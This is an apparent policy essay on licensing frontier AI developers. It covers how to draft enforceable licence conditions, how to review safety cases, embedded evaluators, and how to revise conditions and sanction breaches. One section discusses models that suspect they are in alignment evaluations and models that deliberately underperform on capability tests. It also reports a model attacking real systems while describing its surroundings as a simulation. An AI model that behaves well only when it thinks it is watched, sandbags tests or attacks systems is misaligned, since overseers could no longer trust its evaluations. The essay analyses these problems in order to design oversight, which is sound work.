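Allowing exceptions makes a condition stricter in practice, because staff who must break a rule to deal with an emergency soon get used to breaking it, and an inspector then can't tell which breaches were emergencies. Each exception needs its own limit, such as a log entry or a notice within 24 hours, or staff will gradually come to use the exception instead of following the rule.

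Stating the reason for a condition is also worthwhile. English planning authorities must give clear and precise reasons for every condition they impose. In an AI licence, the reason would help a court interpret an unclear phrase and help the authority notice when the condition was no longer needed.

### Six tests from English planning

Councils in England routinely attach conditions to planning permission, which is permission to build on land or change its use. *Use of planning conditions* (2014), the government's guidance, sets six tests for each condition. A council should not use a condition that fails any of them, even if the applicant suggested it.

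| Test | Question in planning | Use in an AI licence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Would the council have to refuse permission without it? | Transfers fully |
| Relevant to planning | Does it serve a planning purpose? | Becomes relevance to the safety purpose of the licensing law |
| Relevant to the development | Does it deal with an effect of this development? | Narrow for a model licence, much wider for a company licence |
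| Enforceable | Could the council detect a breach and put it right? | Transfers, except where no remedy exists |
| Precise | Is it clear what the developer must do, and when? | Transfers fully |
| Reasonable | Is the burden justified? | Transfers, but depends on uncertain estimates of harm |

The question about necessity comes from an old government circular that Board and Smith still recommend. If the council would have granted permission without the condition, the condition needs "special and precise justification". Board and Smith add that inspectors won't impose a condition merely because the applicant agrees to it or because "it is always used". Both warnings apply to AI. A leading developer might gladly accept a costly condition that it already meets and its smaller rivals don't, so the authority should ask what the condition prevents before imposing it.

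Requiring conditions to be relevant to the licensing law's purpose also helps prevent officials from using them for unrelated ends. An authority that could stop a release would have great power over a company, and officials might be tempted to use that power to influence what a model tells people about politics or where the company builds its offices. If the statute limited the authority to preventing severe harm, a condition on either would fail this requirement.

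How the second relevance test applies depends on the kind of licence. *Tests and key questions* says that a planning condition can't be used to fix a problem that existed before the development. By the same logic, a licence for one new model couldn't require the developer to fix an older one. A company licence could, because it permits all of the company's activities.

The enforceability test needs the most adjustment. *Tests and key questions* treats a condition as unenforceable if a breach would in practice be impossible to detect or remedy. Most planning breaches can be remedied, for example by making an owner pull down a wall, but nobody can recall published model weights. If the authority applied the test literally, it would have to drop the conditions that matter most. It should instead make such conditions apply before the irreversible step, so that a developer breaches them by going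 ahead without consent and an inspector has a chance to spot the breach in advance.

Planners have a standard device for this, the Grampian condition. It is a hold point worded as a prohibition. The developer may not start building, or let anyone move in, until something specified has happened. This wording also works when the required action depends on someone the licence doesn't bind. A council that can't order an applicant to build a junction on somebody else's land can still forbid the applicant to open a supermarket until the junction exists. Similarly, an AI authority with no power over the outside company that builds a developer's test environments could forbid the developer to run a model in an environment until that company had shown it was sealed.

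The guidance warns against using a Grampian condition where there is no prospect at all that the required action will happen in time. An AI authority should heed this warning, because RAND's highest security level is still years away, and a condition that barred training until a developer reached it would in effect be a ban. A legislature may want such a ban, but an official shouldn't create one through the wording of a security condition.

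Some features of planning permission don't suit AI licences. Planning permission usually stays with the land whoever owns it, and under the guidance it is inappropriate to limit a permission to a particular company. An AI licence depends on the competence of the company that holds it, so it should not pass to a buyer automatically. English councils also generally need the applicant's written agreement before they impose a condition that must be met before work starts. The same rule for AI licences would let developers veto the hold points they most dislike. It would be enough for the AI authority to show the developer a draft and allow about ten days for it to point out any impossible deadlines.

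Planning practice is divided on standard wording. The guidance says authorities should tailor conditions to specific problems and not impose blanket standard ones without considering whether they are necessary. Yet the *National Planning Policy Framework consultation government response* of August 2026 promises national model conditions as part of a revised policy on conditions, which the government adopted largely as proposed. The first are due before the end of the year. *Webinar Questions and Responses* reports a poll at the Planning Inspectorate's January webinar in which 91% thought model conditions would be beneficial but only 56% said they would use them. For AI, standard wording is on balance better, because with so few licensees, each will compare its licence with the others, and unexplained differences would look like favouritism. The authority could publish model conditions and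 give reasons whenever it departed from them.

### Redrafting a promise into a condition

Developers' safety frameworks contain many sentences like this one:

> The developer will ensure adequate safeguards before release.

A licence condition that only required adequate safeguards before release would be nearly useless. The developer would decide what is adequate, nobody would have to see the evidence, and "release" would be undefined. If something went wrong, the authority would have to prove months later, against the developer's own experts, that the safeguards had been inadequate at the time.

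The first repair is to turn the promise into a prohibition, as a Grampian condition does:

> The licensee may not release a model until the authority has consented in writing.

A release without consent is now a breach, however good the safeguards were, and a court could decide the case by comparing the date of release with the date of consent. But the developer can't tell what it must do to get consent, and the authority could refuse for any reason or none.

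The next draft therefore needs a standard, such as how hard the safeguards are to defeat. A team approved by the authority could spend 300 hours trying to make the model help with a list of dangerous tasks. If skilled attackers cost $200 an hour, a model that passes would withstand about $60,000 worth of effort. That would stop most individuals but not a well-funded group, so the authority might require more hours for a more capable model.

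> The licensee may not release a model until the model has passed an attack test and the authority has consented in writing on the basis of the results.

"Release" also needs a definition. If it meant only a public launch, a developer could give early access to a thousand business customers without consent. The definition should cover giving access to anyone outside the company except named testers. Internal use needs its own condition, because most safeguards for public use are irrelevant to a company's own engineers.

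The condition also needs to set dates. The developer has to test the version it will release, and recently enough that the result still applies. The authority needs a deadline too, since a company could lose much of its lead over its rivals while it waits for a decision. If the authority misses the deadline, it is better to let the developer ask a tribunal to order a decision than to treat silence as consent, as some licensing systems do. Treating silence as consent would allow dangerous models to be released whenever the authority had a backlog.

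Finally, the condition should require a record and allow an exception for urgent repairs. It should also require a repeat test, because someone may publish a cheap new way round the safeguards a month after release, and state what happens if the developer does not meet that requirement. *Webinar Questions and Responses* gives similar advice for existing buildings, where it is too late for a hold point. It says the condition should set a timescale and state what happens if the owner misses it, which may be that the use must stop.

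The finished condition is an illustration, and its figures are invented:

> 1. The licensee may not release a model until the authority has consented in writing. "Release" means giving access to the model or its weights to anyone except the licensee's staff and the testers named in its application.
> 2. At least 30 days before the planned release, the licensee must send the authority a report of an attack test on the version it plans to release. The test must have ended no more than 60 days before the report.
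> 3. In an attack test, a team approved by the authority spends 300 hours trying to make the model help with the tasks on the authority's confidential list. The model fails if an assessor appointed by the authority finds that it gave correct help with any task in three out of five attempts.
> 4. The authority must decide within 21 days of receiving a complete report, and must give reasons for a refusal. It may refuse only if the model failed the test or the licensee is in breach of another condition. If the authority misses the deadline, the licensee may ask the tribunal to order a decision but may not release the model.
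> 5. The licensee must keep the full transcripts of each test, the names of the testers and a digital fingerprint of the tested version for five years, and must produce them within two working days of a request.
> 6. While the model remains available, the licensee must repeat the test every 90 days. If the model fails, the licensee must withdraw it within 48 hours and may not restore access until it passes.
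> 7. The licensee may release an urgent security repair to a model that already has consent without waiting for new consent. It must notify the authority within 24 hours and complete a new attack test within 14 days.
> 8. Only the authority may vary this condition, by the procedure in the licensing law.
>
> Reason: to prevent members of the public from using a released model to get help with mass-casualty attacks.

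The digital fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files. If anyone changes the files, the code changes too, so an inspector can check in minutes whether the model on sale is the one the team attacked. Four repeat tests a year would take 1,200 hours and cost $240,000 at the same hourly rate, which is little for a company with a $1 billion research budget.

The condition has grown from eight words to more than 300, and it still has gaps. A developer could train its model to refuse the tasks that earlier teams had tried, so the authority would have to keep changing the list. The order to withdraw a model is useless once its weights are public, so the test for such models should also allow the team to retrain them.

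The specific condition also covers much less than the original sentence, which seemed broader because it left its scope open. The condition deals with people who misuse a released model, but not with a model that misbehaves on its own. An authority that wants the broader coverage could also keep a general duty to make adequate arrangements for safe release, and rely on the specific condition when it needs to prove a breach.

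### Four drafting faults

The commonest fault is an undefined word that carries the whole duty.

> The licensee must maintain adequate monitoring of its models.

A new AI authority would lack the guidance and industry practice that give "adequate" its meaning in British nuclear licences. Smith warned in 2024 that underspecified requirements could leave critical gaps in an AI licensing system. If a condition required only "adequate" monitoring, a developer that monitored 2% of its traffic could claim to comply. The authority can keep the word if it also specifies who decides what is adequate and by what standard. It might set a minimum without fully defining good monitoring, for example by stating that monitoring is not adequate if it misses more than one in ten of the records of bad behaviour that inspectors have planted.

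Some conditions let the licensee rewrite the standard.

> The licensee must comply with its safety framework, as updated from time to time.

If a licence condition requires a developer to follow its own safety commitments, the developer could delete an inconvenient commitment and still comply. This risk is real, given how the leading developers have treated their past commitments. The condition should therefore refer to a dated version of the commitments and require approval for any change that weakens them. Improvements could take effect at once, with notice to the authority, so that the condition doesn't discourage them.

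Planners call a related fault a tailpiece, which is a phrase such as "unless otherwise agreed in writing" at the end of a condition. Board and Smith tell councils to remove them all. *Webinar Questions and Responses* explains that planning law already has a procedure for varying conditions and that the courts don't allow a separate approval system alongside it. In an AI licence, a tailpiece would let one official and one company change a safety duty by email without the public or other licensees knowing.

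A third kind of condition can be met without making anyone safer.

> The licensee must carry out at least 10,000 adversarial tests before each release.

The quickest way to reach a required number of tests is to write ten weak ones and have a program reword each of them a thousand times, which would not reduce the danger. California's count of driver takeovers in automated vehicles had a similar flaw. Before adopting a measure, the drafter should look for the easiest way to meet it and ask whether doing so would reduce the danger. A count of successful attacks by a team that the developer doesn't control would be harder to manipulate, so the release condition above uses one.

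The fourth fault is a duty that nobody can check.

> No employee may reveal the licensee's research insights to anyone outside the company.

An engineer can give away an important idea in one sentence over dinner, leaving no trace. Neither the developer nor the authority can then prove whether the condition was met, so it fails the planners' test of enforceability. A better version would require steps that leave a record, such as limiting each sensitive project to a list of named staff, logging who opens its documents, and interviewing people when they leave the company.

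A duty that is hard to police can still be checked. If a licence bans punishing staff who report dangers, for example, a victim can complain, produce emails and get their job back. The drafter can test a condition by asking whether any realistic evidence would show a breach, and who would have it.

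## Checking applications and continuing compliance

An authority has to check a developer's claims when the developer applies for a licence, and keep checking them for as long as it holds the licence, because both the company and its models keep changing. The main difficulty is that the developer knows far more than the authority, because it built the model, ran most of the tests and employs many of the people who could interpret the results.

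### From filing to decision

An application to release a new model should identify the exact version, describe who will get access and how, and report every safety test, including those the model failed. It should also contain a safety case explaining why the results justify release. The authority first checks that nothing is missing, and its deadline for a decision runs from the day the application is complete. Otherwise a developer could submit an incomplete application and let the time run out while officials asked for the rest. The authority also needs a deadline for listing everything missing, perhaps ten days, or it could delay a decision indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more documents.

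Somebody other than the developer then has to examine the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside teams that run their own tests, specialists who try realistic tasks, and reviewers who study the company's methods. OpenAI used reviewers for its study of whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss, a model with published weights, to a dangerous level. Few organisations outside the leading companies could have repeated that experiment, so the reviewers criticised its design, and OpenAI changed it on their advice. An authority could similarly repeat some of the cheaper tests, choosing them after the developer had filed, and review the methods of those it couldn't afford to repeat.

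The authority also needs a standard of proof. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, start from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless the developer shows convincingly that it isn't. On that approach, inconclusive evidence leads to a refusal. It is harder to say how much evidence is enough. In one sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least 1 in 10 million of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No test could show that a model meets this limit. If a model passes a series of independent trials without a single failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that:

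failure rate < 3 ÷ number of trials (approximately)

Three hundred trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million such trials, and nobody knows how to build a fair trial of a catastrophe. The law could require 95% confidence for claims about things developers can measure, such as how well a model resists attack. For all other claims, the authority would have to be satisfied by the evidence as a whole and give reasons that a court could review.

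### When the authority misses its deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law under which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers, but thinks the blueprint avoids this by giving up the only firm means of stopping a release.

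Suppose an authority can run four evaluations at once, each takes 30 days, and the deadline is 45 days. If seven developers apply on the same day, the authority finishes four evaluations on day 30 and the other three on day 60, which is 15 days late. If a missed deadline counts as approval, three models go on sale with their evaluations half finished, and one of them may be the most dangerous of the seven. If it counts as refusal, three developers that did nothing wrong have to wait or apply again.

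Khan suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative, and 15 extra days would be enough here. An extension wouldn't help an authority that always received more applications than it could handle. In that case, Khan would match the authority's funding to the number of evaluations, which application fees could do more or less automatically. Most of the money would have to go to expert staff and secure facilities, since testing a model takes far less computing than training one.

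Each default also affects how developers and officials behave. If an unanswered application counts as approved, developers gain from a weak authority and have a reason to lobby against its budget. If it counts as refused, officials can avoid blame for a disaster by leaving applications unanswered, because the models are never released.

Under the American drug law of 1938, as *Certified Safe* recounts, a new drug was approved automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration refused it within 60 days. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects, the reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The country escaped a disaster largely because of her stubbornness. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the agency's explicit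 approval before a drug could be sold.

Refusal therefore seems the better default for a new frontier model, and the developer could appeal to a tribunal, as the specimen release condition allows. Approval is a reasonable default for a small update to a licensed model, because the likely harm is smaller and the developer can usually withdraw the update.

### Safety cases

A safety case covers one system in one setting, whereas a safety framework covers everything a company builds. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, a scope, an argument and evidence. The figures in this example are invented, and its expiry terms are adapted from one of their sketches.

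| Part | Example | What a reviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, stated as a claim | Offering this model through an app gives novices no meaningful help in making a known biological weapon | Does "known" leave out anything worse? |
| Scope | The weights stay on the company's servers, and the case expires after a year or after further training above 10% of the original compute | Could better tools make the model more capable sooner? |
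| Argument | A novice must complete two difficult laboratory steps, and the model helps with neither | Is there a route that avoids both steps? |
| Evidence | In a trial, 2 of 30 novices completed the steps with the model and 2 of 30 without it | Could groups this small hide a doubling of the success rate? |

The reviewer has to question the argument as hard as the evidence. If another route to the weapon exists, even a perfect trial of the two steps doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. A developer that follows a safety framework must also show that doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

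In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR was persuaded mainly by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. A licensing authority should send back a case like this even if it believes the conclusion, because the same survey might not reveal the danger when a later model can automate research.

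According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases suit high-stakes decisions about a particular system, especially when the technology changes too fast for anyone to write adequate rules in advance and its developer knows the most about it. Safety cases also need reviewers with enough time and skill to find their faults. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases give false assurance and that little empirical evidence shows they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

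Their more serious worry is about future models. The simplest argument for a safe release is that the model can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries. This argument has become hard to make for cyberattacks since models broke into real companies in 2026. A developer must now argue that its safeguards would hold or that the model wouldn't use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to show either reliably for much more dangerous systems.

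### Choosing the checker

Government staff can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, and they don't depend on the company they assess for their income. Khan thinks the case for using them is strong while there are only about five frontier developers. The US government uses private assessors for cloud computing services because it couldn't assess so many itself, but it could manage five companies. However, the government lacks much of the talent and the methods it would need. It would have to hire people from the developers, often for less money, and many would later want to go back. Khan therefore recommends rules on conflicts of interest and a cooling-off period before staff can return to industry.

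Independent verification organisations, the private bodies that several bills before Congress would use, could hire specialists faster. Their usual weakness is that the company they check pays them. For example, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. A licensing law could pool funding by charging every licensee a levy and letting the authority choose, pay and rotate the verifiers.

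Assessors placed inside the company can watch decisions that outsiders never see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late to catch the dangers of internal use and reveal little about the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every copy. Apollo evaluates AI models and hopes to do this embedded work itself. Working inside the company could weaken assessors' independence, because they may come to like the people they work with and the company has so far written the terms.

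Government staff should make the licensing decision. They can order private verifiers to repeat tests and use embedded assessors to monitor training and internal use. If an authority also delegated the decision, it would have to accept whatever the verifiers or assessors concluded.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A voluntary arrangement at Anthropic shows what access embedded assessors can obtain. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR and compared such assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic supplied six METR staff with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

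In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to staff. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give more of the terms.

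| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and length | Six people | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected tests | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing about models used only internally | Nothing from staff interviews unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
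| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request them for non-public information | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sam Altman had pledged employee-level access in September, and Transluce says its arrangement is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots as a first step but concludes that they fall short of the pledge. The pilots improve on the 2025 contracts, under which outside testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

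A developer's right to redact an outside assessment can have a larger effect than its wording suggests. METR spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't provide the missing material because it might help other developers advance faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

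Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence from the public is plausible, since publishing the details could speed up the race that worries METR, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator. A licence could require the developer to give the regulator the full report in confidence and let a neutral person settle disputes about what the public may see. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which provides some protection but keeps the evidence within OpenAI's organisation.

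Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies and no power that Anthropic can't take back. The last point most weakens the comparison with banks, whose examiners have access by law. A licence condition would easily fix this by making access compulsory, though the social ties would remain.

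### Models that suspect a test

An alignment evaluation gives a model a chance to deceive, cheat or evade control and records whether it does. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had, in 96% of cases, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, passing doesn't show how it would behave when it thinks nobody is checking.

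The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding bad behaviour, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it, or believe it and act no differently. To interpret the 96%, an authority would also need to know how often the model considers the same possibility during ordinary work. If it did so just as often, the suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from real use. Suspicion also doesn't always improve behaviour. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as a simulation and attacked real systems anyway.

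The figure does show how little evidence a cautious authority might be left with. Suppose a model passes all 500 runs of a test but writes in 480 of them that it suspects a test. If the authority counts every run, the failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. If it trusts only the 20 runs without any sign of suspicion, the limit rises to about 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. Even those 20 runs may mislead, because they could be unusually easy cases or ones in which the model suspected a test without writing it down.

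Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made its model safer or only taught it to do well on alignment tests.

A licence can still rest partly on tests, depending on what they measure. A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't affect a check that a sandbox has no internet connection. It is a moderate problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the model might deliberately do badly, but testers can look for signs of this in its reasoning or retrain it to try harder. It is a severe problem for tests meant to support a claim that the model won't misbehave when it has the chance. For that claim, an authority should give more weight to records of what the model did in real internal use. It should also require containment that would work even if the claim were false.

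### After the licence is granted

A safety case can become outdated within weeks if the developer retrains its model or gives it new tools. The licence should therefore require the developer to renew the case when the model passes the limits stated in the case's scope, and let inspectors check records in between. Inspectors can use the formula for clean trials to work out how many records to read. If 5% of training runs broke a condition, a random sample of about 60 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did (3 ÷ 0.05 = 60). The inspector must choose the sample, because the developer could leave out the bad runs.

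Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If crossing a threshold triggers burdensome duties, the developer shouldn't decide doubtful cases. The licence could let the authority decide, or start the duties as soon as an approved assessor considers it plausible that the model has crossed the threshold.

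An assessor who has checked several companies' monitoring systems is more likely to notice what one of them lacks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment that METR ran in early 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

An authority that relies on a licensee's knowledge can end up relying on the licensee's judgement too. The FAA certifies new types of aircraft, but it has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft, and the FAA could not hire enough engineers to replace them.

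Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed after faulty readings, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 found that some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew the results of a simulator test but did not tell the FAA. In that test, a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they perceived undue pressure.

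Boeing had also made the software much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change but its key certification engineers did not.

*Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process remarkably successful, citing a total of two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024. That figure excludes the two crashes of FAA-certified aircraft because foreign airlines operated them. Delegation probably helped the FAA certify many safe aircraft, but it failed on a new system whose dangers the manufacturer had underestimated. A frontier AI model is likely to have many dangers that its developer doesn't anticipate.

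Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. The FAA must also review key safety assumptions about new critical systems, including how pilots will react, before it delegates the checking. An AI authority could adopt all these rules. The last would be the most useful, because it would stop a developer from certifying the newest and least understood parts of its model.

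An authority can also be captured through its tests. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the developers and use measurements they supply. A neutral law based on benchmarks written by industry would in effect be industry's own rules. Khan doesn't propose to exclude the companies, which have most of the expertise. The authority should publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, keep the final say over the text, and consult the public before changing any binding requirement. It should also keep a test team that can examine a model without the developer's help. The team would be expensive for the few models it examined each year, but without it the authority couldn't tell whether the evidence in an application was sound.

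## Changing conditions and responding to breaches

Even a well-drafted condition will eventually stop fitting the activity, because the developer alters its model or the authority learns of a new danger. The licensing law therefore needs one procedure for changes the licensee wants and another for changes the authority wants. It also needs sanctions for licensees that break their conditions.

### Changes the licensee may make alone

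American reactor operators alter their plants constantly, and the NRC could not review every new pump. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the text of July 2026, lets an operator change its plant or procedures without approval if the technical specifications in the licence stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. Otherwise the operator must apply for a licence amendment under section 50.90, a process that includes notice for public comment and consultation with the state. The criteria compare the change with the plant's safety report, and cover four kinds of effect:

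- more than a minimal increase in how often an accident or malfunction happens, or in how much harm it does (four of the eight criteria);
- an accident of a new type, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
- a changed or exceeded design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- a departure from the method of calculation behind the safety report.

Without the last criterion, an operator could switch to a less conservative calculation and make a weaker plant look as safe as before.

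The operator must record why each change it makes without NRC approval needed no amendment, and must send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The weakness is that the operator decides which changes need approval. At the San Onofre plant in California, Southern California Edison installed redesigned steam generators between 2009 and 2011, after deciding that most of the redesign needed no approval. A tube leaked in January 2012, and the company permanently closed the plant the next year. An NRC review might also have missed the fault, but no one outside the project was required to check for it.

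In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would give operators more freedom. An operator could use calculated risks of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity to show that an increase is minimal. It could also adopt new methods of analysis without approval if the NRC had approved its programme for checking such methods. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from using better software. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

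The basic distinction suits AI well, although nobody can calculate an AI equivalent of core damage frequency. The authority could divide common changes like this:

| Change | Developer may proceed alone | Approval needed first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A fault repair or small update that passes the same tests | Further training beyond the scope of the safety case, or an unexpected gain in a dangerous capability |
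| New tool | A second search engine | The first ability to run code on outside systems or spend money |
| Removed safeguard | A replacement filter that blocks at least as much in the same test | Removal or weakening of any safeguard on which the safety case relies |
| New test method | An extra test | A replacement for a test that supported the approval |

A regulator is most likely to miss changes to a model's tools. Giving a model access to a company's payment system leaves its weights unchanged, so a digital fingerprint of its files would not reveal the new access. The developer's record should therefore also list the model's tools and permissions. Testers often have to switch off safeguards, and the authority could approve this in advance for named staff working in a sealed environment.

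Small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose a developer may release, without approval, any update that raises attackers' success rate by no more than 3% of its current level. After 20 such updates, the rate could be about 1.8 times its original level (1.03^20). Section 50.59 allows some drift like this because the safety report used for comparison includes the operator's earlier changes. An AI licence should require each update to be compared with the last version the authority approved.

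AI safety tests go out of date within months, so the authority should approve replacements quickly. It should also approve each one individually until developers have more to check new tests against. The NRC's idea of approving a programme for checking methods would avoid repeated approvals, but it suits reactors better than AI. Reactor engineers can check a new calculation against physical experiments and plant data. An AI developer has much less to check a new safety test against, and would be free to choose the one its model passed.

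### New demands on an existing licensee

The backfit rule limits when the NRC can require changes to a plant it has already licensed. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new requirement. According to eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, the NRC must normally show in a documented analysis that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the cost, including lost operating time.

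The NRC doesn't have to pass this test if the change is needed to bring the plant into compliance with its licence, ensure adequate protection of the public, or apply a new definition of "adequate". It must still give its reasons in writing, though in an emergency it can do so after issuing the order. NRC guidelines describe backfitting as an inherent part of regulation that should happen only after formal, systematic review.

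The rule also counts it as a backfit when NRC staff start to interpret an existing regulation more strictly. British nuclear operators have less protection against a stricter reading of "adequate".

The argument for protecting licensees from new conditions is strong in nuclear power. A company spends billions on an approved design and expects to run the plant for decades, and it might never build it if officials could demand a redesign every year. But this protection may leave older plants below the standard that the regulator would set for a new one.

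AI developers have a weaker claim to this protection. A model may be at the frontier for less than a year, so most new conditions could apply to the next model instead. The test would also be much harder for an AI authority to pass, since it would have to show a substantial gain in safety when nobody knows how likely the harm is. The authority should have to publish a draft, consider costs and give reasons, but not prove the size of the safety gain. Something close to the American test would be fair for buildings and hardware. If a developer had just built a secure data centre to an approved design, the authority should need a very good reason to make the developer rebuild it.

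An AI authority would need the power to change one licensee's duties without rewriting its regulations. The FAA can do this through licence conditions. Its *License Order No. LLO 19-110A (Rev 4)*, for example, modifies a SpaceX launch licence and sets requirements as conditions of that licence.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Reactor licences run for decades, and the NRC's July proposal would lengthen renewed ones. Terms of that length would be far too long for AI. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, it would fall by a factor of 2^(36/8), or about 23, even during a three-year licence. A condition based on a compute figure would then cover very different models at the end of the term than at the start.

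A licence should end on a fixed date, because the company must then stop the licensed activity until it gets a new one, which gives it a reason to apply early. A condition should instead have a review date and remain in force until the authority replaces it. If the condition simply expired, the company would be free of a duty and would have a reason to delay the review.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is trying the opposite approach. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026), a law firm's briefing, several NRC regulations will expire automatically on 8 January 2027, and some future ones will carry a conditional expiry date of at most five years. The NRC moved the rule on aircraft impacts to a separate rulemaking after it attracted significant adverse comments. Automatic expiry removes obsolete rules, but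 it makes safety depend on somebody noticing which rules are still needed.

A reasonable arrangement for AI would be to license each company for about three years, permit each model only until its safety case expires, and review every numerical limit twice a year. The authority should bring the review forward if there is an incident or a model performs much better than forecast. It would have to keep these reviews short to leave enough time for inspections.

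### The ladder of sanctions

If a licensee breaks a condition, the authority needs several options stronger than a warning letter but less severe than closing the company.

| Step | What the authority or a court does | Breach that might justify it at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Records the breach and asks for an explanation | An incident report two days late |
| Corrective order | Requires a repair by a set date | A monitor that misses too many planted records |
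| Fine | Takes money | Repeated failure to keep test records |
| Restriction | Narrows the licence | Sandboxes that fail inspection, so no more hacking tests |
| Suspension | Stops a model or activity until the fault is fixed | Release of a model without consent |
| Revocation | Ends the licence and orders the company to keep its weights secure | Persistent breaches, or management that can't be trusted |
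| Prosecution | Punishes the company or individuals | Deliberate lies to the authority |

The reactor regulations listed by the NRC provide for most of these, including revocation, suspension or modification of a licence for cause, and criminal penalties.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should usually begin with persuasion and move to increasingly severe sanctions if it fails. Companies respond to persuasion partly because they know these sanctions can follow. Starting with persuasion suits honest mistakes, since a developer that expects a fine for every report will report less. But the authority should be free to start with sanctions if the breach was deliberate or the company concealed it.

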